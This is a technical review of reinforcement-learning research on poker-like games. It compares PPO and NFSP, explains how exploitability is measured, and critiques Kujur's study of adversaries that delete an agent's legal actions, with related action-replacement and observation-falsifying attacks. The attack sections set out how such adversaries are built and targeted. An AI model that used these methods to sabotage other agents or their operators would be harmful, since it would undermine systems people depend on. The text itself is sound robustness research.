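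The two studies also compared PPO with different versions of NFSP. Reddi and colleagues used NFSP with the same PPO inside it, so their result isolates the effect of averaging. Rudolph and colleagues used the original NFSP, which learns its best response with DQN, so their result reflects the whole algorithm, including any weakness in DQN.

Game size also matters. Rudolph and colleagues count 936 information sets in Leduc, counting both players' sets and treating the two suits as different cards. Ten million samples give each information set more than 10,000 visits on average, which is plenty for learning precise probabilities, something averaging does well. In abrupt dark hex, the same number of samples can reach less than 40% of the 27 million information sets, and a small bias in the agent's probabilities matters less.

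To separate these explanations, someone would have to train PPO in Kuhn and Leduc with an entropy weight of 0.05 to 0.2 and compare its exploitability with NFSP's. Neither group did this, so the advantage of tuned PPO remains unproven for poker. The five larger games are not poker games. They end in a win, a loss or sometimes a draw, so the agents never have to decide how much to risk. Four of them hide the opponent's moves, whereas poker shows every bet and hides the cards. Liar's dice, the fifth, is the closest to poker because it has private dice and public claims that may be bluffs. PPO's lead over NFSP was smallest there, but one game is too few to establish a pattern.

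Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tuned NFSP themselves while expecting it to lose, so they published the full procedure for others to check. They tested only the original NFSP, although many variants exist, and all the algorithms seemed to be still improving when training stopped. Their code also gave NFSP separate networks for each seat, while PPO used one network for both. Sharing a network lets experience from one seat improve play in the other, which may have helped PPO within a fixed training budget.

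### Noise in policy gradient training

Even when PPO is well tuned, both players' random choices add noise to its feedback. Fan and Farina attribute much of this noise to *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), PPO's usual way of calculating the advantage.

The first player's opening check in Kuhn poker shows how large the effect can be. If the first player checks the Queen against the Jack and both players follow the equilibrium where *a* = 0, the second player checks two-thirds of the time and the first player wins one chip. Otherwise the second player bluffs, and the first player wins two chips by calling or loses one by folding. The first player wins 2/3 of a chip on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.94. Averaged over both possible opposing cards, checking the Queen is better than betting it by only 1/6 of a chip. The agent has to detect that difference under noise more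 than five times as large, even before the random deal adds more variation.

Fan and Farina's remedy is to learn the value of each action and use it in place of the sampled outcome. During training, they let the value network see both players' cards. The playing network still sees only its own. For a game that pays out only at the end, their estimate of the advantage of action *a*₀ in situation *s*₀ is

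*A* = *Q*(*s*₀, *a*₀) − *V*(*s*₀) + *d*₀ + λ*d*₁ + λ²*d*₂ + …

where *d*ₖ = *V*(*s*ₖ₊₁) − *Q*(*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ)

Here *Q* is the estimated value of an action, and *V* is the average of *Q* over the actions a player might take, weighted by their probabilities. After the last action, the actual result replaces *V*. The number λ, set to 0.95, controls how much later steps count. Each *d* corrects for an error in the value estimates. If the estimates are exact, every *d* is zero and only *Q* − *V* is left, which is the true advantage with no noise. In the Kuhn example, the check against the Jack would then score exactly 2/3 minus the average value of the situation, however the rest of the hand went.

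Value estimates are never exact in practice, so the method replaces noise from random play with errors from the value network. Fan and Farina prove that this helps if the network is accurate enough and the later actions differ in value. In matching pennies, an error below a quarter of a point is enough.

The method, VRPO (variance-reduced policy optimisation), was tested in liar's dice, abrupt dark hex and abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, with five seeds per game. Its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of every policy gradient method it was compared with, and it used about 5% more computation. The comparison included two forms of PPO and magnetic mirror descent, all tuned well enough to beat the results that Rudolph and colleagues had reported, so the gain is unlikely to come from weak baselines. However, a 15% reduction leaves most of an agent's exploitability in place, and the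 exact measurements again come from games other than poker.

Fan and Farina trained VRPO in two-player no-limit hold'em, where its advantage estimates varied clearly less than those of either form of PPO. Over a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, VRPO won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They do not claim a decisive win, and the match does not show how much an opponent built to exploit VRPO would win from it.

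### Finding an exploiter when exact calculation is too costly

To compute an exact best response, the program first works out how likely each hidden situation is at each of the exploiter's information sets, given the deal and the agent's known strategy. It then works backwards from the end of the game and picks the action with the highest average result at each information set.

For example, the second player in Kuhn poker might bluff with half of their Jacks and bet every King. When this player bets against a Queen, the bettor holds the Jack a third of the time. Calling loses 2/3 of a chip on average and folding loses one chip, so the best response is to call. Repeating this comparison at every other information set gives the full best response.

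The calculation grows with the number of information sets, but careful programming makes it feasible for much larger games. For a version of liar's dice in which each player has two four-sided dice, Rudolph and colleagues cut the time from 527 seconds with a standard library to under half a second. Their five main games take up to about 90 seconds each, whereas the standard library ran out of memory on all of them. Full-size Texas hold'em is far larger than any of these games.

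The alternative is to train an opponent to exploit the agent. The researcher first freezes the agent, so that it stops learning and its action probabilities stay fixed. To the exploiter, the agent's choices are then random events with fixed odds, like the shuffle of the cards. This turns the two-player game into a single-player problem, which suits ordinary reinforcement learning much better because the agent's strategy no longer changes as the exploiter learns. Some best response is always deterministic, so DQN's inability to mix actions, a serious weakness in a poker player, does no harm in an exploiter.

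*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers et al., 2020) generalizes this approach. Its exploiter combines reinforcement learning with tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing an action. A neural network guides the search and learns from the resulting games. The method can be applied to other games with little change, whereas earlier methods for large poker games relied on poker-specific knowledge.

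Whatever the training method, an exploiter's average winnings give only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, which is the amount the best possible opponent would win. If the exploiter wins 0.1 chips per hand, averaged over the two seats, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.1 chips per hand. If it wins nothing, the agent may be strong, or the exploiter may have missed a weakness.

In Kuhn poker, a weak exploiter can make a flawed agent look better than a perfect one. A first player who checks every card and then calls only with the King loses 1/6 of a chip per hand to a best response, which bluffs with every Jack. Against an exploiter that never learns to bluff but otherwise plays correctly, the same player breaks even over the six possible deals. A perfect first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand to a best response.

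Two studies can get similar results and still both underestimate how much an opponent can win. Before their main experiments, Rudolph and colleagues repeated two of Sokota and colleagues' approximate measurements for magnetic mirror descent. They obtained about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe, where the earlier figure was 0.15, and about 0.20 in abrupt dark hex, the same as before. The measurements appear repeatable, but exploiters with similar training can overlook the same weakness, so the true values could be well above both studies' figures.

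Luck adds a separate error, which can push the measured winnings above the true figure. In the Kuhn example with the full best response, the standard deviation is about 1.2 chips per hand, so the average over 10,000 hands has a standard error of about 0.012 chips. Researchers who train several exploiters and report the most successful one should also test it on new hands, since its measured winnings are probably due partly to luck.

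In the published results, none of the three groups ran even this weaker test, which would mean freezing its hold'em agent and training an exploiter against it. Heinrich and Silver, and Fan and Farina, reported matches against established poker programs. Reddi and colleagues matched their NFSP agents against ReBeL, which combines learning with search, and the agents usually lost despite training on twice as many samples. These experiments therefore show how PPO, NFSP and Q-network agents fare against particular opponents in full-size poker, but they don't measure the most that an opponent could win.

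## How an adversary that removes legal actions works

Suppose an agent playing first in Kuhn poker checks with the King and then faces a bet. Calling is certain to win two chips. In the attack Kujur studies in *When Actions Disappear*, a second program runs between the game and the agent. It has access to the agent's card and the betting so far, and it can delete "call" from the list of legal actions before the agent chooses. The agent isn't told that an action was removed. It can then only fold, so it loses its ante despite holding the best card in the deck.

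The agent under attack is the *victim* and always sits in the first seat. The program that deletes actions is the *adversary*, and its rule for which actions to delete at each information set is a *mask*. Kujur intends this setup to represent situations where someone controls the platform an agent runs on and can disable some of its capabilities. In most of the experiments the adversary sees the victim's private card, but in one it sees only public information.

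### Two nested problems

The attack combines two optimisation problems. The victim looks for the strategy π that wins the most under a given mask *M*:

π\*(*M*) = the π that maximises *V*(π, *M*)

Here *V* is the victim's average winnings per hand. The adversary looks for the mask that leaves even this best strategy with as little as possible:

*M*\* = the *M* that minimises *V*(π\*(*M*), *M*), using at most *k* masked information sets

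The limit *k* is the adversary's *budget*.

An exact solution would require working out the victim's best play under every possible mask. This is feasible in Kuhn poker, where each of the victim's six information sets can keep both actions or lose either one, giving 3⁶ = 729 masks. Leduc has far too many masks for this approach, and Kujur describes the general problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves large cases efficiently.

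Kujur's program alternates between the two problems instead. The victim and its opponent play 500 hands under the current mask and learn from them as usual. The adversary then makes one update, and the cycle repeats 20 to 30 times. The opponent is not told which actions are missing, but it also adapts to the mask, soon learning from its winnings that certain bets always work.

In the small games the adversary keeps a table with a preference for each possible deletion and converts the preferences into probabilities. It learns with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The reward is the victim's average loss. In larger games a neural network replaces the table, and deleting nothing is also an option.

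A mask normally removes one action at an information set and never removes the last remaining action. Kuhn poker has two actions at each decision, so removing one leaves the player only one legal move. A Leduc player facing a bet still has two actions left after one is removed.

The adversary trains on every information set at once. To enforce the budget, Kujur then keeps only the *k* deletions the adversary is most confident in, measured by how far its top probability exceeds an even split. The adversary can be highly confident in a deletion that harms the victim very little.

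### What makes an information set worth attacking

A good target has a high *reach probability*, which is how often play arrives at the information set, and a large *value gap*, which is how much the victim loses there by taking the dictated action instead of its best one. Kujur multiplies the two to estimate the victim's loss from a deletion.

The table gives exact numbers for the equilibrium of Kuhn poker at *a* = 0, where the first player always checks, assuming that the adversary deletes the better of the two actions.

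| Victim's situation | Reach probability | Value gap (chips) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, opening | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen, opening | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/18 |
| King, opening | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Jack, facing a bet | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Queen, facing a bet | 2/9 | 0 | 0 |
| King, facing a bet | 1/18 | 3 | 1/6 |

A player holds the King and faces a bet in only one hand in eighteen, because the opponent bets against it only when bluffing with a Jack. But folding the King turns a gain of two chips into a loss of one, a gap of three chips. Multiplying the gap by the frequency therefore gives the same result as for the Jack, where a player faces a bet three times as often. The gap is zero wherever an equilibrium player is indifferent between the two actions.

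Kujur estimated the same quantities from the hands the agents played and the values in their Q-tables. The estimates repeatedly ranked three information sets near the top: the Jack facing a bet, the Queen's opening and the King facing a bet. These are the three with a non-zero product in the table.

A simple "greedy" adversary needs no training. It picks the decision points with the highest products and deletes the victim's best action at each. With a budget of three, this left the victim at −0.29 ± 0.09 chips per hand, compared with −0.22 ± 0.02 for the learned adversary after the same short training and −0.19 ± 0.06 for random deletion. The ranking is useful, though the intervals overlap.

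### What the damage bound assumes

Kujur also turns the product into a formal bound. If a mask dictates the action at a single information set *h*, then

loss ≥ ρ(*h*) × [*Q*(*h*, best action) − *Q*(*h*, dictated action)]

where ρ(*h*) is the reach probability and *Q* is the expected number of chips from an action. For a mask on several information sets, the paper adds up the products as an approximation.

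Adding them up assumes that the deletions are independent. Kujur acknowledges that a deletion can change reach probabilities and values later in the hand, and calls the bound local. But the inequality can fail even for a single deletion if the victim is allowed to relearn.

A victim can avoid the loss of at least 1/6 of a chip per hand that the table implies for deleting the King's call. It can switch to the equilibrium at *a* = 1/3, where the first player always opens with a bet when holding the King. It then never needs the missing call and loses only the usual 1/18 of a chip per hand.

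Deleting only the King's opening bet costs the victim nothing either, since the equilibrium at *a* = 0 never uses it. If the adversary deletes both the bet and the call, the King has to check and then fold, and the opponent can safely bet every hand after a check. The victim's best reply is to check the other two cards as well, then fold the Jack and call with the Queen. The Jack and the King lose one chip against either opposing card, while the Queen wins two from the Jack and loses two to the King. The total over the six deals is −4, or −2/3 of a chip per hand. Each deletion is harmless alone, but together they cost the victim an extra 11/18 of a chip per hand, whereas the sum of the products predicts 1/6.

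The sum can also overestimate the loss. For the greedy adversary's three targets, the products add up to 7/18, which predicts a total loss of 4/9. Once both players adjust, the true loss is 1/3, close to the 0.29 that Kujur measured.

The loss from removing legal actions depends heavily on the opponent. In the companion study, Kujur removed all of the victim's bets and calls in Kuhn poker, so that it could only check or fold. The calculated total loss was 2/9, or 0.222, and the measured loss against an opponent with a fixed equilibrium strategy was 0.228. When the opponent kept learning, it learned to bet, since a bet always won the ante, and the loss rose to 0.926.

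The expected loss would be exactly one chip against a perfect opponent. The learning opponent picks a random action 15% of the time, and half of those actions are checks. A check leads to a showdown, which is worth zero on average, so the expected loss is 0.925 chips. By the same reasoning, the loss is 0.975 at 5% exploration and 0.85 at 30%, and Kujur's measurements at those settings are within 0.003 of both. The product formula is accurate when nobody reacts to the attack, but here it accounts for less than a fifth of the damage.

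### Two measures of the choice that remains

Kujur uses the same ingredients to measure how much freedom a mask leaves. *Reach-weighted contingent action capacity*, or CAC_w, is

CAC_w = sum of ρ(*h*) over the victim's information sets with at least two actions left

CAC is the average number of real choices the victim has per hand. An equilibrium player with *a* = 0 always has one at the opening and faces a bet in 4/9 of hands, which gives 1.44. The companion study reports 1.473 for ordinary Kuhn play. The refined version, CAC_v, multiplies each term by the value gap, so a choice between two equally good actions adds zero.

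In the Kuhn experiments, Kujur compared these measures with the victim's winnings across all budgets, using ten seeds for each learned and random condition. The correlation was 0.77 for CAC_w (0.80 for the learned masks alone) and 0.81 for CAC_v. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because capacity and winnings both fall as the budget grows, so almost any count of deleted actions would correlate with the damage. The difference between the two measures is also small, and CAC_v depends on the victim's own value estimates.

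With the budget fixed at three masked information sets, the learned masks left more capacity than the random ones (0.68 against 0.37), but the victim did slightly worse under the learned masks. Kujur concludes that it matters which choices remain as well as how many, and describes low capacity as necessary but not sufficient for collapse.

Even "necessary" is too strong if collapse means a heavy loss. Under the mask that forces the victim to check and fold with the King, it still chooses freely with the Jack and the Queen. It has 4/3 real choices per hand, slightly fewer than the usual 1.44, yet it loses twelve times as much as an equilibrium player. In Leduc, CAC_w can miss a deletion altogether, because an information set reduced from three actions to two still counts the same.

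When Kujur deleted the victim's opening bets but left it free to call or fold, the victim lost only 0.065 chips per hand, compared with 0.926 when the calls were deleted too. *A Minimal Decision Capacity Threshold Prevents Catastrophic Exploitation in Self-Play RL*, a shorter companion account of the work, presents this as a sharp threshold between no choice and a minimal one. But the equilibrium at *a* = 0 never opens with a bet, so deleting only the opening bets takes away nothing the victim needs. If the one remaining choice were whether to open with the Jack, the victim would still lose a full chip per hand. Betting the Jack would only increase the loss, because the opponent would know that a bet meant a Jack.

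### The published Kuhn mask, worked by hand

Kujur gives one mask that the adversary learned when its budget was effectively unlimited. With the Jack, the victim must check and then call a bet. With the Queen it must bet, and with the King it must check and then fold to a bet. The victim has no choices left, because it can't check with the Queen and so never faces a bet after checking with that card.

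The victim checks only with the Jack or the King, so the opponent's best response to a check is to bet. This wins two chips if the victim has the Jack, because it has to call, and one if it has the King, because it has to fold. The victim opens with a bet only when it has the Queen, so the opponent's best response is to fold the Jack and call with the King.

| Victim | Opponent | Play | Result for victim |
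|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | check, bet, call | −2 |
| Jack | King | check, bet, call | −2 |
| Queen | Jack | bet, fold | +1 |
| Queen | King | bet, call | −2 |
| King | Jack | check, bet, fold | −1 |
| King | Queen | check, bet, fold | −1 |

The total is −7, so the victim loses 7/6 of a chip per hand, or about 1.17. This is worse than folding every hand.

The learning opponent chooses at random 15% of the time, so the expected loss in the experiment is about 1.04. Kujur measured a loss of 0.98 ± 0.07 at full budget, which is consistent with this prediction. In a separate test, new victims lost 1.032 ± 0.009 when they played under a mask trained against a different victim.

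The adversary did not learn the most damaging mask possible. A player holding the Jack can lose at most two chips against each opposing card, and a player holding the King at most one, because the King loses only by folding. The published mask causes both of these maximum losses. However, it forces a player holding the Queen to bet, which loses one chip in total over the two possible deals, while forcing a check and then a fold would lose two. That one change would raise the average loss from 7/6 of a chip per hand, seven-eighths of the maximum, to 8/6, or 4/3, the most any mask can cause.

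An incomplete mask can be much less damaging. If the victim could still call with the King, the rest of the published mask would cost it only 1/3 of a chip per hand. The opponent could no longer bluff with the Jack, and a bet with the Queen would win two chips from the Jack but lose two to the King.

### The budget sweep

Kujur varied the budget from zero to six in Kuhn poker. The figures are the victim's average winnings over ten seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

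| Budget *k* | Learned mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 ± 0.07 | −0.02 ± 0.07 |
| 1 | −0.21 ± 0.07 | −0.02 ± 0.07 |
| 2 | −0.24 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.25 ± 0.04 | −0.21 ± 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.28 ± 0.04 | −0.41 ± 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.72 ± 0.21 | −0.66 ± 0.01 |
| 6 | −0.98 ± 0.07 | −0.92 ± 0.00 |

The learned mask is clearly more damaging than the random mask only at budgets of one and two. At a budget of four, the random mask does more harm, and the intervals don't overlap. The intervals overlap at budgets of three, five and six.

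This is a poor result for an adversary that is supposed to choose its targets well. Forcing the victim to check and fold with a King takes two deletions and costs it 2/3 of a chip per hand, more than twice the loss that the learned masks caused with four deletions. A likely reason is that the method of enforcing the budget ranks each deletion separately by confidence, which doesn't ensure that it keeps both of the King's deletions.

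In the published mask, the adversary was least confident about the Queen, at 0.95 against 0.98 or 0.99 for the others. Dropping the Queen's deletion would leave a four-deletion mask that costs a full chip per hand. Since the average at *k* = 4 was only 0.28, most of the masks in the sweep probably had a different ranking. The wide interval at *k* = 5 could also be because some masks had blocked both of the King's options and others had not.

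The learning rule may also contribute. The small-game adversary uses REINFORCE without a *baseline*, an average that the method normally subtracts from each reward. As long as the victim loses money overall, every deletion the adversary tries becomes more likely, including the bad ones. With only 20 to 30 updates, the adversary could easily end up giving a high probability to a deletion just because it happened to try it early.

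With random masks at *k* = 6, the victim gets −0.92 with no visible variation between seeds, the same as if it always checked and folded. If the masks deleted either action with equal chance, different seeds would produce different games. The random mask in this sweep therefore seems to choose its information sets at random but always delete the bet or call.

If so, it is a strong baseline for the learned mask. Averaged over every way of deleting one action at each of the six information sets, the loss to a best response is about 0.55 chips per hand. Deleting every bet and call raises that loss to a full chip. The sweep therefore probably understates the learned mask's advantage over truly random deletion at full budget, but it still shows that the adversary uses small budgets badly.

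### Removing an action and replacing it

Most attacks on reinforcement learning agents falsify what the agent observes or the rewards it learns from. Fewer change the agent's action after it has chosen. *When Actions Disappear* compares this kind of replacement with the removal of legal actions in Kuhn poker. The replacement adversary has the same information set and training budget as the removal adversary, but it swaps the victim's chosen action for another legal one or lets it stand. Over ten seeds, the victim averaged −0.24 ± 0.09 under replacement and −1.01 ± 0.09 under removal, compared with −0.02 without an attack. Kujur describes removal as four times as damaging and explains that replacement preserves the victim's ability to choose.

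Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a framework that covers both removing and replacing actions. They separate the agent's strategy π from the actions that take place, and connect the two with a function P(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* takes place in situation *s* when the agent's strategy is π. Removal sets the deleted action's probability to zero and scales up the rest. Replacement uses a different function P.

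Whether a victim can recover depends on the function and on what the victim records. A fixed swap only changes the names of the actions, so a victim that records the action it chose can adapt. Suppose the adversary swaps "call" and "fold" whenever the victim holds the King and faces a bet. Choosing "call" now loses one chip, and with Kujur's settings the entry for "fold" overtakes the entry for "call" after roughly twenty such hands. The victim then chooses "fold", the adversary turns this into a call, and the victim wins its two chips again.

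If the victim records the action that took place, it never makes this correction. Its table correctly shows that calls win and folds lose, so it keeps choosing "call" even though it ends up folding. Langlois and Everitt prove that this kind of Q-learning converges to the values of the unmodified game, and so learns to play as if nobody were interfering, provided it continues to experience every action in every situation.

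Kujur's victim isn't informed of the replacement, so it presumably records the action it chose. In a two-action game, an adversary that sees only the information set can either swap the actions or leave them alone, and the victim can undo a swap. Most of the remaining damage would then come from the adversary switching between the two options during training, which makes the victim's table temporarily wrong.

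A replacement adversary that also saw the victim's choice could change every call to a fold and leave folds unchanged. A victim holding the King would then fold whatever it chose, as if "call" were missing from the list. Such an adversary can reproduce any removal attack in Kuhn poker, so the best replacement attack is at least as damaging as the best removal attack. The fourfold gap is a fair comparison of two particular programs, but it doesn't show that removal is more powerful than replacement in general.

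Research on action replacement usually restricts the adversary in other ways. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), the adversary takes control with a fixed probability α and plays the worst available action. This limits how often the adversary can interfere, whereas Kujur's budget limits where it can interfere. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the adversary adds bounded noise to the action. This works for continuous actions, such as how hard a robot pushes, but not for discrete ones, such as folding in poker.

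### Falsifying what the agent sees

An interferer can also give the agent false information instead of removing actions. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) defines this kind of *observation attack* as one in which the attacker sees the true situation and shows the agent a different one, which the agent then acts on. The cards and the betting don't change. If the agent has stopped learning, the attacker faces an ordinary single-player problem and can use reinforcement learning to solve it. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) describes itself as the first study of such attacks on trained reinforcement learning agents.

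In the Kuhn poker program from OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games, the agent receives its seat, its card and the betting history, according to *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An attacker could therefore show it the wrong card. Suppose a victim has learned the equilibrium at *a* = 0 and stopped learning, and the attacker then swaps the King and the Jack in what the victim sees. The victim calls every bet with the Jack and folds the King. An opponent who bets after every check wins 11/9 of a chip per hand, or about 1.22, slightly more than under the published mask. A victim that kept learning would adapt to the swapped cards and recover completely, as it does from a fixed swap of actions.

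No one appears to have published a test of an observation attack on a poker agent. The nearest example among board games is in Go. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) added two moves to a position without changing the best reply and found cases where strong programs then preferred a bad one. Unlike a falsified card, the extra stones were actually part of the position the program had to play.

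## What action removal cost each algorithm, and why

Kujur tested the learned mask on tabular versions of Q-learning, PPO and NFSP. The figures are the victim's average winnings in chips per hand over five seeds. The Q-learning agents trained without a mask for 10,000 hands in Kuhn and 15,000 in Leduc, then played the same number of hands under attack.

| Game | Algorithm | No mask | Learned mask | Drop |
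|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Q-learning | −0.05 | −0.98 | 0.93 |
| Kuhn | PPO | −0.05 | −0.85 | 0.80 |
| Kuhn | NFSP | +0.12 | −0.45 | 0.57 |
| Leduc | Q-learning | +0.05 | −3.50 | 3.55 |
| Leduc | PPO | −0.08 | −3.32 | 3.24 |
| Leduc | NFSP | −0.01 | −1.58 | 1.57 |

A neural version of NFSP also did badly in Leduc-5, which has ten cards in five ranks. Its average fell from −0.13 ± 0.09 to −1.89 ± 0.16 under the learned mask and to −0.89 ± 0.06 under a random one.

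All the agents lost heavily, but NFSP's drop in Leduc was less than half of Q-learning's. Kujur nevertheless concludes that the weakness is the same for every algorithm. The difference between NFSP and Q-learning looks smaller on the normalised scale reported with these results, which runs from 0 for the largest possible loss in one hand to 1 for the largest possible gain. That scale covers 26 chips in Leduc, so Q-learning's −3.50 becomes 0.367 and NFSP's −1.58 becomes 0.440.

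The victim and its opponent use the same learning algorithm in these experiments, so changing the victim's algorithm also changes the opponent's. NFSP may have lost less because it played a weaker opponent, so its smaller loss doesn't show that it is the more robust algorithm.

### Splitting the loss in two

Some of the loss under a mask would fall on any victim, however well it played. The masked game has its own equilibrium and its own value, which is what a perfect victim wins on average against a perfect opponent. The total loss is therefore the sum of two parts:

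normal value − actual winnings = (normal value − masked value) + (masked value − actual winnings)

The first part is the game's loss, which learning cannot remove. The second is the learner's loss, the amount by which the victim falls short of the masked game's value. The learner's loss can be negative because the opponent's mistakes add to the victim's winnings.

In Kuhn poker, the published full-budget mask has a value of −7/6, so the game's loss is 7/6 − 1/18 = 10/9, or about 1.11 chips per hand. The Q-learning victims averaged −0.98, so the learner's loss is about −0.19. If the other seeds produced similar masks, the whole drop came from the game, and the victims lost slightly less than 7/6 because the opponent sometimes explored at random.

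### How a Leduc player can lose more than its ante

A player who checks and folds every hand loses at most one chip on average, but a mask can remove those actions, so a result as low as −3.50 is possible.

Under the usual rules, a Leduc player can fold only when facing a bet, so the first player in a round can only check or bet. An adversary that deletes the check forces a bet. If the opponent then raises, the victim has already used its own raise for that round and can only fold or call, so deleting the fold forces a call.

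If a mask makes both deletions in both rounds, whatever cards the victim holds, the victim has no choices left. An opponent with a King raises in the first round, which puts five chips from each player into the pot. One time in five, the public card is the other King, and another raise wins 13 chips. Otherwise, of the four cards the victim might hold, two lose to the King, one ties, and one pairs the public card and wins, so a raise earns the opponent 13/4 chips on average. The opponent's average profit with a King is therefore 13/5 + 4/5 × 13/4 = 5.2 chips.

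A harsher mask differs only in that the victim must fold, instead of call, when it has paired the public card and faces a raise. The victim therefore folds its best hands and pays in full with its worst. The table shows the opponent's average winnings with best play against each mask.

| Opponent's card | Victim must always bet and call | Same, but a pair must fold to a raise |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −0.2 | −0.2 |
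| Queen | +2.1 | +4.4 |
| King | +5.2 | +9.6 |
| Average | +2.37 | +4.60 |

The first average agrees with a result from Murgoci and colleagues. They found that a best response wins 2.366 chips a hand, averaged over the two seats, from a player who raises 95% of the time and never folds.

A mask needs deletions at 42 information sets to make a perfect player lose 4.6 chips per hand. Kujur's learned Leduc masks covered about 48 in one diagnostic and 65 in another, so the adversary had more than enough deletions to do this. The measured −3.50 could therefore come entirely from the changes to the game. Confirming that would require the value of each learned mask, which depends on exactly which actions it deleted.

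The victims were not perfect players. In the companion study, Kujur calculated the exploitability of a Leduc Q-learning agent as 1.63 before any actions were removed. That is closer to the random player's 2.37 than to zero, and higher than the figures Murgoci and colleagues give for a player who always checks or calls (1.467) and one who folds 95% of the time (1.093). This weakness doesn't show in the pre-attack average of +0.05 because both seats were making mistakes that largely cancelled out.

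The opponent also plays Leduc badly, so it may well fail to exploit the mask fully. In that case, the masked game's true value is lower than the victim's measured average.

### The decision capacity threshold

The companion study tests the split more cleanly because it removes fixed actions instead of using a learned mask. Kujur trained agents for 10,000 hands, removed one or more of the victim's actions, and continued for another 10,000. Kujur's main claim is that play collapses when the victim has no real choices left and stays close to equilibrium when it has at least one.

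The value of the masked game predicts the Kuhn results without referring to the number of choices. It also predicts the result in matching pennies, where the victim can no longer choose heads.

| Game | Actions removed | Normal value | Masked value | Measured winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Opening bets | −0.056 | −0.056 | −0.065 |
| Kuhn | All bets and calls | −0.056 | −1 | −0.926 |
| Matching pennies | Heads | 0 | −1 | −0.851 |

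A first player who can't open with a bet can still play the equilibrium that always checks first, so the game's loss is zero, and the learner's loss is about 0.01. Without bets or calls, the game's loss is 17/18 of a chip and the learner's loss is slightly negative. The opponent's random exploration accounts for the gaps in the last two rows. With that exploration, the expected result is −0.925 in Kuhn and −0.85 in matching pennies, where the opponent loses a point for a wrong guess.

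Several other results in the study follow from the same values. The average was between −0.925 and −0.927 whether the bets and calls were removed after 3,000, 10,000 or 17,000 hands, because the masked game is worth −1 whenever it begins. Kujur also removed the opening bet at random in half the hands, measured −0.049, and concluded that intermittent removal does not cause a collapse. But removing the opening bet in every hand doesn't cause one either, so this experiment cannot show that intermittent attacks are harmless.

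Some of Kujur's boundary cases are evidence against a threshold based only on the number of choices left. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting gives the higher payoff in any single round. A victim that could no longer cooperate had no choices left, but its play did not collapse because, Kujur explains, always defecting is already an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to the missing opening bet in Kuhn poker.

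The study proves that keeping one choice helps the victim whenever best play from that point on is worth more than the forced action. Having a choice is not enough by itself, since being free to open with the Jack, for instance, does not reduce the victim's losses in Kuhn poker.

### What happened in Leduc

In the companion study's Leduc experiments, Kujur removed all of the victim's bets and raises. The victim averaged −0.252 over 20 seeds, compared with about −0.087 normally. *A Minimal Decision Capacity Threshold Prevents Catastrophic Exploitation in Self-Play RL* reports −0.31 from five seeds, and −0.10 when only the opening bet was missing. It describes both the −0.31 and the Kuhn result of −0.93 as a collapse to near-maximal exploitation.

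The two results have little in common. The Leduc victim could still call or fold whenever it faced a bet, so it kept a choice at many information sets, and its capacity was well above zero by the study's definition. It lost less than a third of its ante per hand, far less than under the forced betting and calling worked out above. Leduc-4, which has four ranks in three suits, gave a similar result of −0.185. Neither Leduc experiment tested zero capacity, so they do not support the claim that the threshold holds across poker games.

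Without the victim's raises, the value of Leduc to the victim must lie between −1 and −0.087. The victim can guarantee at least −1 by checking and folding, and the value can't exceed the full game's −0.087 because removing a player's options never raises the game's value for that player. The measured loss of 0.165 could come from the game, the learner or both.

In a diagnostic from the main study, deleting every raise affected 94% of the victim's decisions, while the learned mask affected 66%. Yet the victim lost at least 2.3 chips per hand under the learned mask, about nine times the loss the companion study measured without raises. The masks that cause large losses are those that prevent folding. In Leduc, a player who can't raise wins less with good hands but can still fold bad ones before losing much.

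### When the victim's algorithm cannot matter

With no bets or calls, a Kuhn victim checks and folds whatever it has learned. Its algorithm has no effect on its play, so any difference between algorithms must come from the opponent. Kujur's results in this condition therefore work as a test of the opponents:

| Algorithm in both seats | Victim's average winnings |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.927 |
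| SARSA | −0.927 |
| DQN | −0.994 |
| PPO | −0.500 |
| REINFORCE | −0.500 |
| NFSP | −0.505 |

SARSA is a variant of Q-learning that learns the value of the actions it takes, including its random ones.

The opponent's strategy after a check determines the loss exactly. If it bets the Jack with probability *j* and the Queen with probability *q*, the victim loses

(2*j* + *q*) / 3

chips per hand on average. The opponent's King wins one chip whether or not it bets. A bet with the Jack turns a certain loss into a certain win, while a bet with the Queen turns an even showdown into a win. An equilibrium opponent, with *j* = 1/3 and *q* = 0, wins 2/9 of a chip. A perfect exploiter bets both and wins one chip.

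DQN lost more than Q-learning because it explored less. The share of its actions chosen at random fell to 1% during training, and the predicted loss at that rate is 0.995. When Kujur held exploration at 15%, DQN lost 0.923, close to Q-learning's loss.

The 0.500 loss for PPO and REINFORCE is what an opponent would win by tossing a coin to decide whether to bet. The opponent seems to have failed to learn that betting always wins. Kujur instead attributes the smaller loss to the way these algorithms convert preferences into probabilities, which stops them from becoming fully deterministic and so partly protects them. But the victim has no probabilities to protect, and the conversion does not keep the opponent's betting rate near a half, since a preference gap of 3 gives a rate of 95%.

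PPO can learn this kind of exploitation. The PPO victim in the main study lost 0.85 in Kuhn, more than the 2/3 of a chip per hand that a mask can cost at most against an opponent that chooses at random. The two studies list the same learning rate, clipping limit and entropy bonus for tabular PPO, so the difference remains unexplained.

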